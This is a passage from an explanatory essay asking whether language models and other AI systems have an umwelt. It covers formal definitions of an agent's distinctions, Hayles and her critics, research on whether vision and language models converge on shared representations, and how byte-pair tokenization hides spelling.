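Here αₐ(*w*; *B*) is the probability that action *a* takes the world from state *w* into set *B*, and σ stands for the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the distinctions needed to determine the probabilities in brackets. The final collection is the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the collections from all the rounds.

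In the example of the printed sentence, the reader with the size tool starts with two classes, small and large. It then gets two editing commands, one that makes any red type large and one that makes all type small. The first command enlarges small red type but leaves small black type small, so the reader can tell them apart the next time it measures size. It now has three classes and eight distinctions.

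A single command still doesn't separate large red type from large black type, because the first command leaves both large and the second makes both small. But the second command turns them into small red and small black type, which the reader can already tell apart. So it can shrink the type, enlarge anything red, and check the size again. It now has all four classes and sixteen distinctions, as many as the screenshot gives, although its only tool for inspecting the page never reports colour.

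The construction in Lemma 1 requires knowledge of how the world works, which an outside observer may have but the agent may not. Ay and Löhr therefore base their final definition of the umwelt on a different test. Two world states count as the same if, for every possible sequence of actions, they give the same probabilities for every sequence of sensor readings. This test never gives more distinctions than Lemma 1 does, and sometimes gives fewer.

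A simplified version of their example shows the difference. A machine displays heads or tails at each step, and an agent can only watch. In its "fair" state, the machine displays the result of a fair coin toss and stays fair. In its "rigged" state, it also displays a fair toss, but then moves with equal probability into a state that shows heads or one that shows tails. After that, it becomes fair permanently. An engineer who can look inside the machine sees four different states, which give sixteen distinctions. The agent sees a run of fair tosses whether the machine started out fair or rigged, so it can't tell those two states apart however long it watches. It therefore has three classes and eight distinctions.

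Ay and Löhr also prove that, under certain technical conditions, there is always a model of the world that uses only the agent's own distinctions and perfectly predicts the agent's readings. For the coin machine, this model represents the rigged state as fair, a mistake that no reading can reveal. *AI in a vat* (2025) applies a related method to the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents. The method merges states that behave the same way, which makes the simulation smaller without changing what the agent can observe.

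By Ay and Löhr's definition, a loop of sensing and acting is enough for an umwelt but isn't necessary. An agent that can sense but not act still has one, provided the world contains differences its sensors can detect. An agent that acts without sensing has none, because only an outside observer can tell what its actions did. Uexküll, by contrast, treated perceiving and acting as two halves of a single unit, the functional circle. The difference matters for a language model during its first training, when it has no functional circle but would still have an umwelt by Ay and Löhr's definition.

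The definition's main weakness is that it leaves out what the agent does with its readings. It covers every possible sequence of actions, including those the agent would never carry out, and takes no account of the agent's memory or policy. The reader of the printed sentence has to remember its earlier size readings to work out the colour, but by this definition a reader with no memory would have the same umwelt. Roberto's guide wire would always be in the mower's umwelt, even while the mower was ignoring it.

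Ay and Löhr's umwelt is best understood as an upper limit on a functional umwelt. It contains every distinction that the sensors and actuators make possible, though the system may use only a few of them. Ay and Löhr say they do not assume these distinctions involve conscious experience.

### Does a steam engine's governor have an umwelt?

A steam engine's governor keeps the engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The engine slows, the weights drop back, and the valve reopens. The governor responds to the engine's speed but not to its colour, so on the functional view it has an umwelt. Emmeche considers it absurd to ascribe a "phenomenal self-world" to such a device.

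That is a good objection to the view that feedback produces experience, but it does not count against a functional umwelt, which implies no experience. A critic could still say that if governors have umwelten, the word is no longer very informative. The best reply is that functional umwelten come in degrees. Yazıcı explains that Uexküll thought more complex animals have more functional circles and therefore more complex umwelten. The governor has one cue and one response, while Soma and Herstad count five cues for Roberto. In Uexküll's account, a honeybee distinguishes two kinds of shape and four colours and has a rich sense of smell.

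The number of classes is a poor measure of how rich an umwelt is. The governor's weights can swing to any height within their range, so an ideal governor would distinguish infinitely many speeds and, by this measure, have a richer umwelt than an animal that distinguished only a few smells. A safer rule is that one umwelt is richer than another if it contains all of the other's distinctions and some more. For example, the screenshot's umwelt is richer than the size tool's. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, including the governor and the tick, but under it, fine measurement of one quantity doesn't count as a wide range of cues.

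*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) further supports the idea of degrees. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but their proof covered only some regulators. Virgo and colleagues prove a different version, in which an observer first chooses a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A thermostat is a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, it keeps the room in that range indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, meaning that each of its internal states stands for a set of possibilities and changes consistently as readings arrive.

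These beliefs can be trivial. A device with only one internal state has only one belief, which never changes. More complicated devices can have beliefs that follow their surroundings closely, and the theorem sets no threshold above which a device counts as having a real model. The beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chooses which states count as good, but the choice is not arbitrary because the interpretation has to fit the system's behavior.

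The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. It applies to the animal in the same way as to a thermostat, and in both cases the beliefs are about the environment. Enactivists think this kind of self-maintenance separates organisms from thermostats, and Virgo and colleagues see a possible connection between their result and the enactive account of meaning. Self-maintenance may explain why the temperature matters to the animal, but an observer does not need it to interpret either system as having a model of its surroundings.

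## The view that language models live in a world of text

A language model without tools has no camera, bumper or thermometer, and it cannot sense the server farms that physically surround it. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, nevertheless ascribes an umwelt to it. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she develops a theory of mind that covers bacteria, plants, animals, people and some AI systems. Her essay *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* applies her ideas to ChatGPT. According to Hayles, a language model senses a "conceptual environment", by which she means the representations it constructs from the billions of human texts it was trained on.

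### Hayles's five criteria

Hayles counts a system as cognitive if it senses, interprets, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns. She chose these criteria to exclude automatic reactions, so a thermostat doesn't qualify. Neither do the frogs in an 1853 experiment by the physiologist Eduard Pflüger, who removed their brains and put acid on their bellies. The frogs still wiped at the acid with a leg, but always in the same way, and they learned nothing. Tree frog embryos meet the criteria better, because they can hatch early when a snake attacks their eggs. Hayles also counts plants as cognitive, although Uexküll denied that they have an umwelt. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly dropped sensitive plants without harming them. The plants stopped folding their leaves in response, and they still didn't fold them when dropped a month later.

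Hayles defines sensing as just receiving information from the environment, and she thinks a language model does this with human writing. She defines interpreting as selecting among options, so an interpretation can be wrong. A model interprets through networks of correlations. It places "cat" near "kitten" and represents their relation as similar to the one between "adult" and "child". It uses many such relations to draw conclusions that nobody wrote down.

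To show that a model responds flexibly, Hayles points out that its answers depend on the context and vary when a user repeats the same prompt. The variation is weak evidence, because the software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, and randomness alone can make answers vary. The dependence on context is better evidence, since a model can explain tides one way to a child and another way to a sailor.

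Hayles's evidence of anticipation is that models predict how people will react. If a story says that someone moved a woman's glasses while she was out, a model can predict that she will look for them where she left them. As for learning, a model acquires its skill with language in training. Afterwards, Hayles writes, it remembers only what is in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. Many chatbots now keep notes between sessions, but the model receives them as more text in that window.

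Hayles concludes that language models are cognitive systems, though without emotions or a self in the human sense. None of her five criteria requires experience, so they support at most a functional umwelt.

### Knowing the human umwelt from outside

Umwelten can overlap. A dog and its owner both see a rabbit, and the dog can also follow its scent, which helps them hunt together. But Hayles holds that no species can live inside another's umwelt. People can learn a great deal about a bat's sonar without inhabiting the bat's world, and she thinks language models know the human umwelt in the same way, from outside. Until now, only people living human lives have described them, so Hayles hopes that models will show people things they have missed about themselves. She notes that the discovery of bias in machine learning systems encouraged research into people's implicit bias.

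Hayles tested this on ChatGPT 3.5 with Henry James's story *The Figure in the Carpet*, in which a critic searches in vain for the secret meaning of a novelist's work. She suggests that selfhood is a similar secret for a language model, which can detect the pattern of selfhood throughout human writing but has never had a self. ChatGPT listed four ways the story relates to the human sense of self, and she would have given a student an A for the answer. In one session, though, it mistakenly called the critic by the novelist's name.

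Comparing a text-only model to a dog or a bat makes the model sound more independent than it is. A dog sees a rabbit directly, whereas the model learns about rabbits from what people have written. A researcher can record a bat's calls and check them against its flight, but the model has only what people have written about themselves. Although it may find patterns across millions of texts that no reader has noticed, it cannot check those texts against the lives they describe.

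Hayles accepts that this is a serious limit. She writes that a language model has no model of the world, only one of language as people use it. In *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an interview for The Good Robot, she said that working out the height of a small stack of coins baffles an AI system, although any kindergartner could build the stack and measure it. Current models can solve this problem by adding up the coins' published thicknesses, but a text-only model depends on somebody having measured the coins first.

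### Context and co-text

Hayles's critics think that a language model handles the traces of human umwelten but has no umwelt of its own. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, the philosopher Christoph Durt makes this case by distinguishing context from co-text. Context is the whole situation in which people use language, including their surroundings, purposes, moods and culture. Co-text is only the text around a word. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and a listener may be able to tell which from the speaker's face, while a language model has only the surrounding words as evidence.

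Durt argues against the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who used the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns part of the word's meaning when told that it is like an oboe. Manning inferred that language models, which learn how words are connected, learn meanings too. Durt replies that the explanation helps people only because they already understand some of the other words. A person who knows no Chinese would learn little from a Chinese book, even if she knew every rule for arranging its characters.

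Durt thinks, however, that models do more than repeat fragments of text. People write in situations that leave patterns in the writing. For example, a sarcastic compliment in a review often comes among complaints. A model can use these patterns to make up for much of the context it lacks. Durt thinks the useful question is how much it can make up for in this way.

Durt also claims that sensors and motors would give a language model only more co-text, since it would still be relating data to other data. By the same argument, an animal would have only co-text too, because its brain, as Uexküll emphasised, receives only nerve signals and relates them to one another. Durt can answer that a baby finds things meaningful before it learns any words. But then the baby differs from the model because things already matter to it, not because of the form in which data arrive. Adding a sensor makes a large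 difference to a functional umwelt, because a thermometer reading changes when the room cools, unlike a stored sentence about the room.

### Language as something people do

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, object to the idea that a corpus contains a language. They argue that people who make strong claims for language models assume that a language is a complete, stable thing that a model could capture, and that data can contain everything essential about it. As enactivists, they think of language as an activity that people carry out together. It includes gestures, pauses, tone of voice and what people leave unsaid, and little of this gets into a text corpus.

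Birhane and McGann find three features of human language missing in language models. People speak as bodies in a shared place, they work together to repair misunderstandings, and they have something to lose if a conversation goes wrong. The last feature extends the argument from self-maintenance to social life. Birhane and McGann compare using a language model to playing a video game that generates new land whenever the player nears the edge. Objects blur when she gets close because the game has no more detail to show, and any resemblance to a real landscape is a coincidence. "LLMs do not perceive," they write, because nothing in a model's operation tracks the physical world around it.

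They are right that a corpus leaves out much of human language, but this does not count against a functional umwelt, since every umwelt leaves out most of its surroundings. The game comparison is less successful. They support it with a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 in which clarifying a point did not improve later answers, but today's models routinely use what a user has told them. If someone asks for help moving a piano and then adds that the third stair is broken, the model can change its plan, even though it has only the user's report of the stair.

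John Cayley, a writer who makes literary works with computer code, criticises Hayles more directly. She describes people and computers as parts of one system in which meanings circulate. Cayley thinks that the computer only transforms formal symbols, and that meaning arises when somebody reads the result. A language model's symbols are tokens, many of which are fragments of words. He doubts that an inert process with no determinate body could have an umwelt.

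The point about tokens shows only that a model's umwelt would differ from a reader's. A tick does not perceive a mammal as people do either. A model's inertness does not rule out a functional umwelt, since the model responds once it receives a prompt. The lack of a determinate body is a harder problem for an experienced umwelt, which needs a subject. It is compatible with a functional umwelt, because the model has one set of distinctions it can make, and each of its many simultaneous conversations supplies its own input.

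### Is the training corpus something a model perceives?

A trained model does not perceive its training corpus, although Hayles's "conceptual environment" comes from that corpus and Birhane and McGann describe language models as statistical models of a corpus. Suppose a web page in the corpus says a footbridge is open. After training ends, a flood closes the bridge and somebody corrects the page. If a user asks about the bridge, a model that cannot search the web will probably still write that it is open. If the user pastes in the corrected page, the model can write that it is closed.

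On Ay and Löhr's definition, a difference belongs to a system's umwelt only if it can affect what the system receives. The correction meets this condition only once it is in the prompt. The trained model therefore perceives only its current input, including the text it has written so far. During training, each passage of the corpus was also briefly an input, and the training program then adjusted the model's settings and went on to the next passage. Similarly, a woman reading a French newspaper perceives the newspaper and not her old French lessons, although the lessons affect what she can distinguish in it.

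Something that perceives nothing can still contain a good deal of information about the world if it is built from text. The psychologist Elan Barenholtz demonstrated this in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one for each word, computed from which words occur together in a corpus. For each of thousands of places, he averaged the vectors of the words in its name, then trained a simple regression to predict its latitude and longitude. On places outside the training set, the predictions accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation. Earlier researchers had reached 88 to 91 percent using the internal activity of the language model Llama-2. Much of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country.

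Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which provide separate vectors for people or places that share a name. With these he predicted the years in which historical figures died as well as he could from the smallest Llama-2 model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that such maps and timelines arise because how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and how often two words for times occur together depends mainly on the interval between the times.

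A table of word vectors thus contains a rough map of the world, but it would be odd to say that the table perceives Lisbon. The same applies to the representations in Hayles's conceptual environment. They are what Uexküll called a counterworld, the internal activity a system uses to deal with its input, although she treats them as what the system senses. These representations matter because they help determine which differences in a prompt the model can use.

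Hayles counts training as both sensing and learning. She could repair her account by counting it only as learning and saying that a model senses its prompt, which her definition of sensing allows. "Sensing" would still mean less than it does for an animal. Even a bacterium has to keep sampling the water around it to survive, and it can swim on and sample again. A model without tools receives only what somebody gives it and cannot sample again. It does perceive the text itself, and can respond to a misspelling or a change of language, so its umwelt includes a sentence about a rabbit but not the rabbit.

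### Perception as a guide to the next step

Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, denies that human perception shows people what reality is like. This is a possible reply to critics who say that a world of sentences is no world at all because it does not show its owner what reality is like. Coal in daylight can send more light to the eye than white paper indoors, but people still see the coal as black and the paper as white. The usual explanation is that the brain works out what the surfaces are like and keeps an internal model of them. Barenholtz questions why the brain would need such a model if the incoming signals already contain enough information to guide behaviour. He thinks that how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move to get through it. On his account, a language model also works without a picture of the world, feeding each word back in to produce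 the next.

Barenholtz takes a similar view of words in a companion essay, *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. A language model represents "red" only by its position relative to words such as "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", yet it can still use language. He concludes that words have meaning through the further words, images and actions they lead to. In a comment on the essay, a reader, John Bishop, objected that models have revealed the structure of an archive of what people once said, not of language itself.

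The objection is a good one, because a machine's ability to continue human text without seeing anything does not show that the people who wrote the text used language in the same way. Barenholtz's argument about perception also has a gap. People can find a door in the dark, when no light from it reaches their eyes, so some stored information about the room must be guiding them.

Even so, Barenholtz is right that perception can guide action without depicting anything, which supports Hayles's view. A tick has no picture of a mammal, but a smell makes it let go at the right moment. If that is enough for a tick to have an umwelt, a language model does not need a picture of reality to have a functional umwelt made of text. But Barenholtz's argument does not show that this umwelt includes the things the text is about. A person walking towards a door sees it get closer, and bumps into it if she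 has misjudged the distance. When a model writes that somebody walked through a door, its next input contains that sentence whether or not there is a door.

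## Do different inputs lead to the same concepts? Two opposed views

A text-only model can respond to a misspelled word and an image classifier can respond to a shadow, so their umwelten differ. They might still form the same concepts, meaning that they treat the same things as alike. For example, both might place lemons closer to oranges than to lorries, although one learned about lemons from recipes and the other from photographs.

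Bosch and colleagues expect different systems to form the same concepts only where their inputs and tasks overlap. They oppose universality, whose best-known defence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). Huh, Cheung and colleagues claim that neural networks trained with different aims and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows of the same objects, and a good enough learner could work out the objects from either.

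Huh and colleagues expect larger and more general models to converge more, for three reasons. Fewer arrangements of concepts work for a thousand tasks than for ten. A larger model is more likely to reach the best arrangement. And neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which leaves fewer possible arrangements.

### Comparing two models by their neighbours

Nobody can compare two models' embeddings number by number. One model may use 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each model places close together. They take images with captions, give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and list each item's nearest neighbours in both. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

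score = (1/*n*) Σ |*V*(*i*) ∩ *L*(*i*)| / *k*

Here *n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of neighbours on each list, and *V*(*i*) and *L*(*i*) are the lists for item *i* in the vision model and the language model. An invented example with five items and two neighbours each, nearest first, shows how it works:

| Item | Vision model | Language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | orange, tennis ball | orange, frying pan | 1/2 |
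| Orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, frying pan | 1/2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, orange | 1/2 |
| Racket | frying pan, tennis ball | tennis ball, frying pan | 1 |
| Frying pan | racket, orange | lemon, orange | 1/2 |

The vision model mostly groups things by shape and the language model by where people use them. The score is the average of the last column, 0.6. Two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of only four possible neighbours. If only the nearest neighbour counts, the models' nearest neighbours match only for the lemon and the orange, so the score is 0.4, and the chance level is 0.25. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of items and the number of neighbours.

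Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. But the highest score between vision and language was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

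### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence, about an idealised world made up of separate events. A learner receives observations of these events and has to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It does this best if the similarity of two embeddings equals, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

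PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

PMI measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Suppose rain and umbrellas each make up a tenth of all observations. By chance, 1 percent of nearby pairs would be rain followed by an umbrella. If the true figure is 5 percent, the PMI is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. Pictures of rain and umbrellas then occur together as often as the words do. A learner that receives only pictures and a learner that receives only words both arrive at 1.61 for this pair, and they also agree about every other pair. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues derived similar layouts of colours from co-occurrences in photographs and from language models.

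The argument depends on events, pictures and words matching one to one, which they don't in real data. People can photograph or describe a wet street in countless ways, and they write far more about plane crashes than about uneventful flights. Some content also fits only one medium. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a small test, more detailed captions did bring language models closer to vision models.

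With this concession, both sides accept that missing information limits how far two models can agree. They still disagree about whether the models will organise shared information in the same way.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offer a proof that different inputs lead to the same concepts under certain conditions. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns by giving similar embeddings to two inputs that its developers have paired as views of the same thing. Balestriero and LeCun prove that separately trained JEPAs learn the same arrangement of embeddings, apart from a rotation, if their training pairs link the same states of the world and only one arrangement is best. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one such proof. If both members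 of every pair show exactly the same state, training never links one state to another. Many arrangements then fit the pairs equally well, so the condition that only one is best fails and the theorem does not apply.

Balestriero and LeCun's experiments are informative regardless of the value of their proof. They trained a small text model, with 109 million parameters (adjustable settings), on the texts of 940 million web images, pairing texts that described the same scene. On Huh and colleagues' test of similarity to a vision model, it scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. Balestriero and LeCun take this as support for convergence, since a model that received only text came closer than any other to a vision model. But the result also supports the view that concepts depend on input, because choosing texts about pictures and deciding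 which to pair brought the models together much more than size did.

### How fine is the agreement?

Vision and language models do represent broad categories in similar ways. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched images to captions without any examples of correct pairs. Their method groups each model's embeddings into clusters, finds the matching between the two sets of clusters that best preserves the similarities within each set, and then rotates one model's embeddings onto the other's. On average, 15.4 percent of captions ended up closer to an image than its own caption did. Random matching would give 50 percent, and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, gives 0.06 percent. The method can match an image of a kitchen with captions about kitchens, but it usually cannot find the caption for that particular kitchen.

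High similarity scores can hide this lack of detail. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave every image the caption of a different but similar image, so that one skier might get another skier's caption. Two annotators agreed that 61 percent of the new captions were wrong. The paper measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among all the images with the pattern among all the captions and equals 1 when the two are the same. CKA was 0.66 after this re-pairing, but only 0.46 when a random fifth of the captions were shuffled instead and the rest left in place. Yet across 22 models built to match images with captions, re-pairing with similar images cut the rate of ranking the assigned caption first to about a tenth of its original value.

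Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether models agree on finer details by adding more items to the collection. With only 1,024 images to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both are good matches. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models, based on ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

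When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to a hundredth of the collection, the score stayed steady as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, that means 10,000 neighbours each, which is a test of broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes the collapse at least partly to scale, since ten neighbours out of millions cover a much smaller region than ten out of a thousand. This correctly explains why the test gets harder, but models that share a kind of input pass the harder test much more often, so the difference between vision and language at this scale is real.

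Captions may leave out the details that would produce finer agreement. To check this, Koepke and colleagues used another model to write descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer descriptions increased agreement, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of images by similarity in each model and compared the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 percent as high as agreement among vision models. The language models agreed closely with each other even about the order of items within a category, so their fine distinctions were not noise.

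Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently, and describe their worlds as "overlapping Umwelten". The experiment makes this likely but doesn't prove it, because even a 500-word description omits much of what a photograph contains. To rule out missing information as the cause of the difference, someone would have to show that the description preserves everything the vision model uses.

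### Does the trend continue?

Present models may agree only roughly, and whether better ones agree more depends on how agreement is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can score higher by chance. Their embeddings contain more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so a deeper model has more pairs that could match by chance.

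To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recorded the scores that chance alone produced, and counted only agreement above that level. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall pattern of distances, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

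Shi and colleagues found that the correction can remove a trend. In one family of language models, applying it to the best-matching layers turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected scores still rose with model size. They consider convergence of the overall pattern an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations among items converge across a whole collection, as measured by the shortest network of links that joins all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

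Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, better scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer went with closer agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It rose to 0.66 with careful descriptions by human writers and was still 0.59 after Herbst and colleagues cut these to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions mattered more than their length. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation, as one would expect if agreement with vision reflects knowledge of visible things.

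So the trend is probably real, at least for broad categories, but it is little guide to where it will end. Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, vision and language models shared more than three in ten neighbours, while two models with the same kind of input shared about five in ten. Complete agreement would therefore be an unreasonable standard for models with different inputs.

### A shared world or a shared human record?

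Agreement between models may come from people rather than from the world. People decide what to photograph and what to write about, and they often choose the same things. A photograph of a wedding and a paragraph about one both reflect that people find weddings worth recording. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that vision and language models directly share little training data, but treats separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open question.

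*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for convergence and shows how hard this separation is. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction in a language model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the categories of image classifiers that had never received text. Using nearly 600 category names, they fitted a rotation from one set of directions to the other, then tested it on 120 held-out categories. Adding a word's rotated direction to a classifier's activity shifted the classifier's output towards the matching category. This worked in all 437 pairs of models, with about 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own direction. It also worked from classifier to language model, at about 20 percent.

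Because these directions change what a model does, they are better evidence about its functional umwelt than similarity scores are. But the classifiers had learned to sort images into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named. About two-thirds of the effect also spread to closely related categories, so much of the match was again coarse. When Murphy and Brostow tried vision models trained without labels, the directions matched those of language models no better than when they randomised the vision models' layers. The human categories may therefore explain much of the result. They can't explain all agreement between vision and language, because Huh and colleagues also found some in vision models trained without labels, although people had still taken and selected the photographs used to train them.

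A shared design can also make models look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity (CKA) of 0.864 among language models before training and 0.612 afterwards, so training made them less alike. This is a good reason to doubt that similarity among language models shows they have discovered the same reality. It is a weaker reason for doubt when one model processes photographs and the other processes captions, because the two have no common input.

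Another objection, a philosophical one, is that matching structure does not show that two models represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a further account of what fixes the content of a representation. The months from January to June and the floors of a six-storey building have the same pattern of neighbours, but one is about time and the other about height. In Uexküll's terms, similarity scores compare counterworlds, and two similar counterworlds could belong to very different umwelten. The objection is less serious when the items are photographs and their captions, because the researchers already know what each item is about. It matters more for claims that the models have recovered reality itself.

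### What each side predicts

Spelling offers a simple test of the two views. Language models receive most words as tokens that don't show their letters, but a large corpus also contains evidence of spelling, such as rhymes, crosswords and names that people spell out. If capable learners converge, larger models should learn spelling from this evidence until tokenization hardly matters. If inputs shape concepts, models should remain worse at spelling words than at other knowledge of the same words, and their mistakes should depend on how the words are split into tokens. Neither side expects a model to spell a word correctly when nothing in its data reveals the letters.

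If different inputs lead to the same concepts, better vision models should increasingly group and confuse images the way people do, even though the models take in patches and people see with moving eyes. The opposing view is that concepts depend on the input. In that case, some differences should remain even after a model matches people's overall accuracy, and researchers should be able to trace them to the patches or the training task.

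The sides also disagree about what happens when developers add images or sound to a language model. Huh and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of combining modalities could be that a model reaches much the same concepts from fewer examples. If they are right, the concepts of a model that has already read enough should barely change. The opposing view predicts that some concepts will change a good deal, especially where writers leave out what anyone can see or hear, so the concept of velvet should change more than the concept of Thursday.

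Data from genomes and scientific instruments give the best chance of telling whether models agree because they share a world or because they share a human record, since people did not write these data. The convergence view predicts that capable models will agree when they learn from different measurements of the same proteins or the same stretch of land. Huh and colleagues make an exception for narrow systems, since one that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. The view that concepts depend on input predicts agreement only about what both sets of measurements register. Such models might also share concepts that people lack. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that two systems could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description.

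## What tokens hide from a language model, and what it recovers

Most language models receive "strawberry" as a few numbers that don't show its letters. Spelling is therefore a good test of how much a model can recover of what its input format hides.

### How byte-pair encoding works

Developers usually choose a model's tokens with byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation programs, which at the time had fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle names or German compounds outside them. The method starts with single letters. It joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a corpus into a new token, then counts again and repeats this as many times as the developers choose.

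The example corpus of Sennrich and colleagues contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pairs e + s and s + t each occur 9 times, 6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest". The next most common pair is w + e, which occurs 8 times in "lower" and "newest". The program breaks the tie by merging the pair it found first, e + s, into the token "es". The second e in "newest" is now part of that token, so the count for w + e drops from 8 to 2.

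The first four merges also apply to "lowest", a word that is not in the corpus:

| Merge | Pair | Count | "lowest" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l, o, w, es, t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l, o, w, est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo, w, est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, est |

(The original method also puts a mark at the end of each word. With the mark, the third merge would attach it to "est".)

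The token list now has ten letters and four merged pieces. If the letters are numbered 0 to 9 and the merged pieces 10 to 13, the model receives "lowest" as 13, 11. It can use what it learned about "est" (11) from "newest" and "widest", but the number 11 doesn't show that the token contains an s.

Real lists are much longer. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, and it splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Capitalizing the word changes the first token to "Str", and adding a full stop directly before the capital changes it to ".Str". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of the word. Together they use 22 different tokens, so a model has to learn the word's spelling many times over.

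Tokens also create boundaries that a reader doesn't notice. Suppose a model trained on the small corpus receives the prompt "lowe", which the tokenizer splits into "low" and "e". A person could finish it as "lower" or "lowest". But the model's training data contains the token "e" followed by "r" and never by "s", because the first merge always joins "e" and "s" into one token. The model will therefore almost certainly write "lower". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) discusses such effects under the name "prompt boundary problem".

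### Lost information and unlearned information

Converting a document to plain text removes its font, colour and handwriting before tokenization, so training cannot recover them.

Letters don't disappear in this way, because a decoding function can turn any sequence of tokens back into characters, as it does when a chatbot's answer appears on the screen. Two words with different spellings therefore never have the same tokens. The model can tell the words apart, but it has to learn how each token is spelled. Likewise, the tokens determine the number of characters in a line but do not show it.

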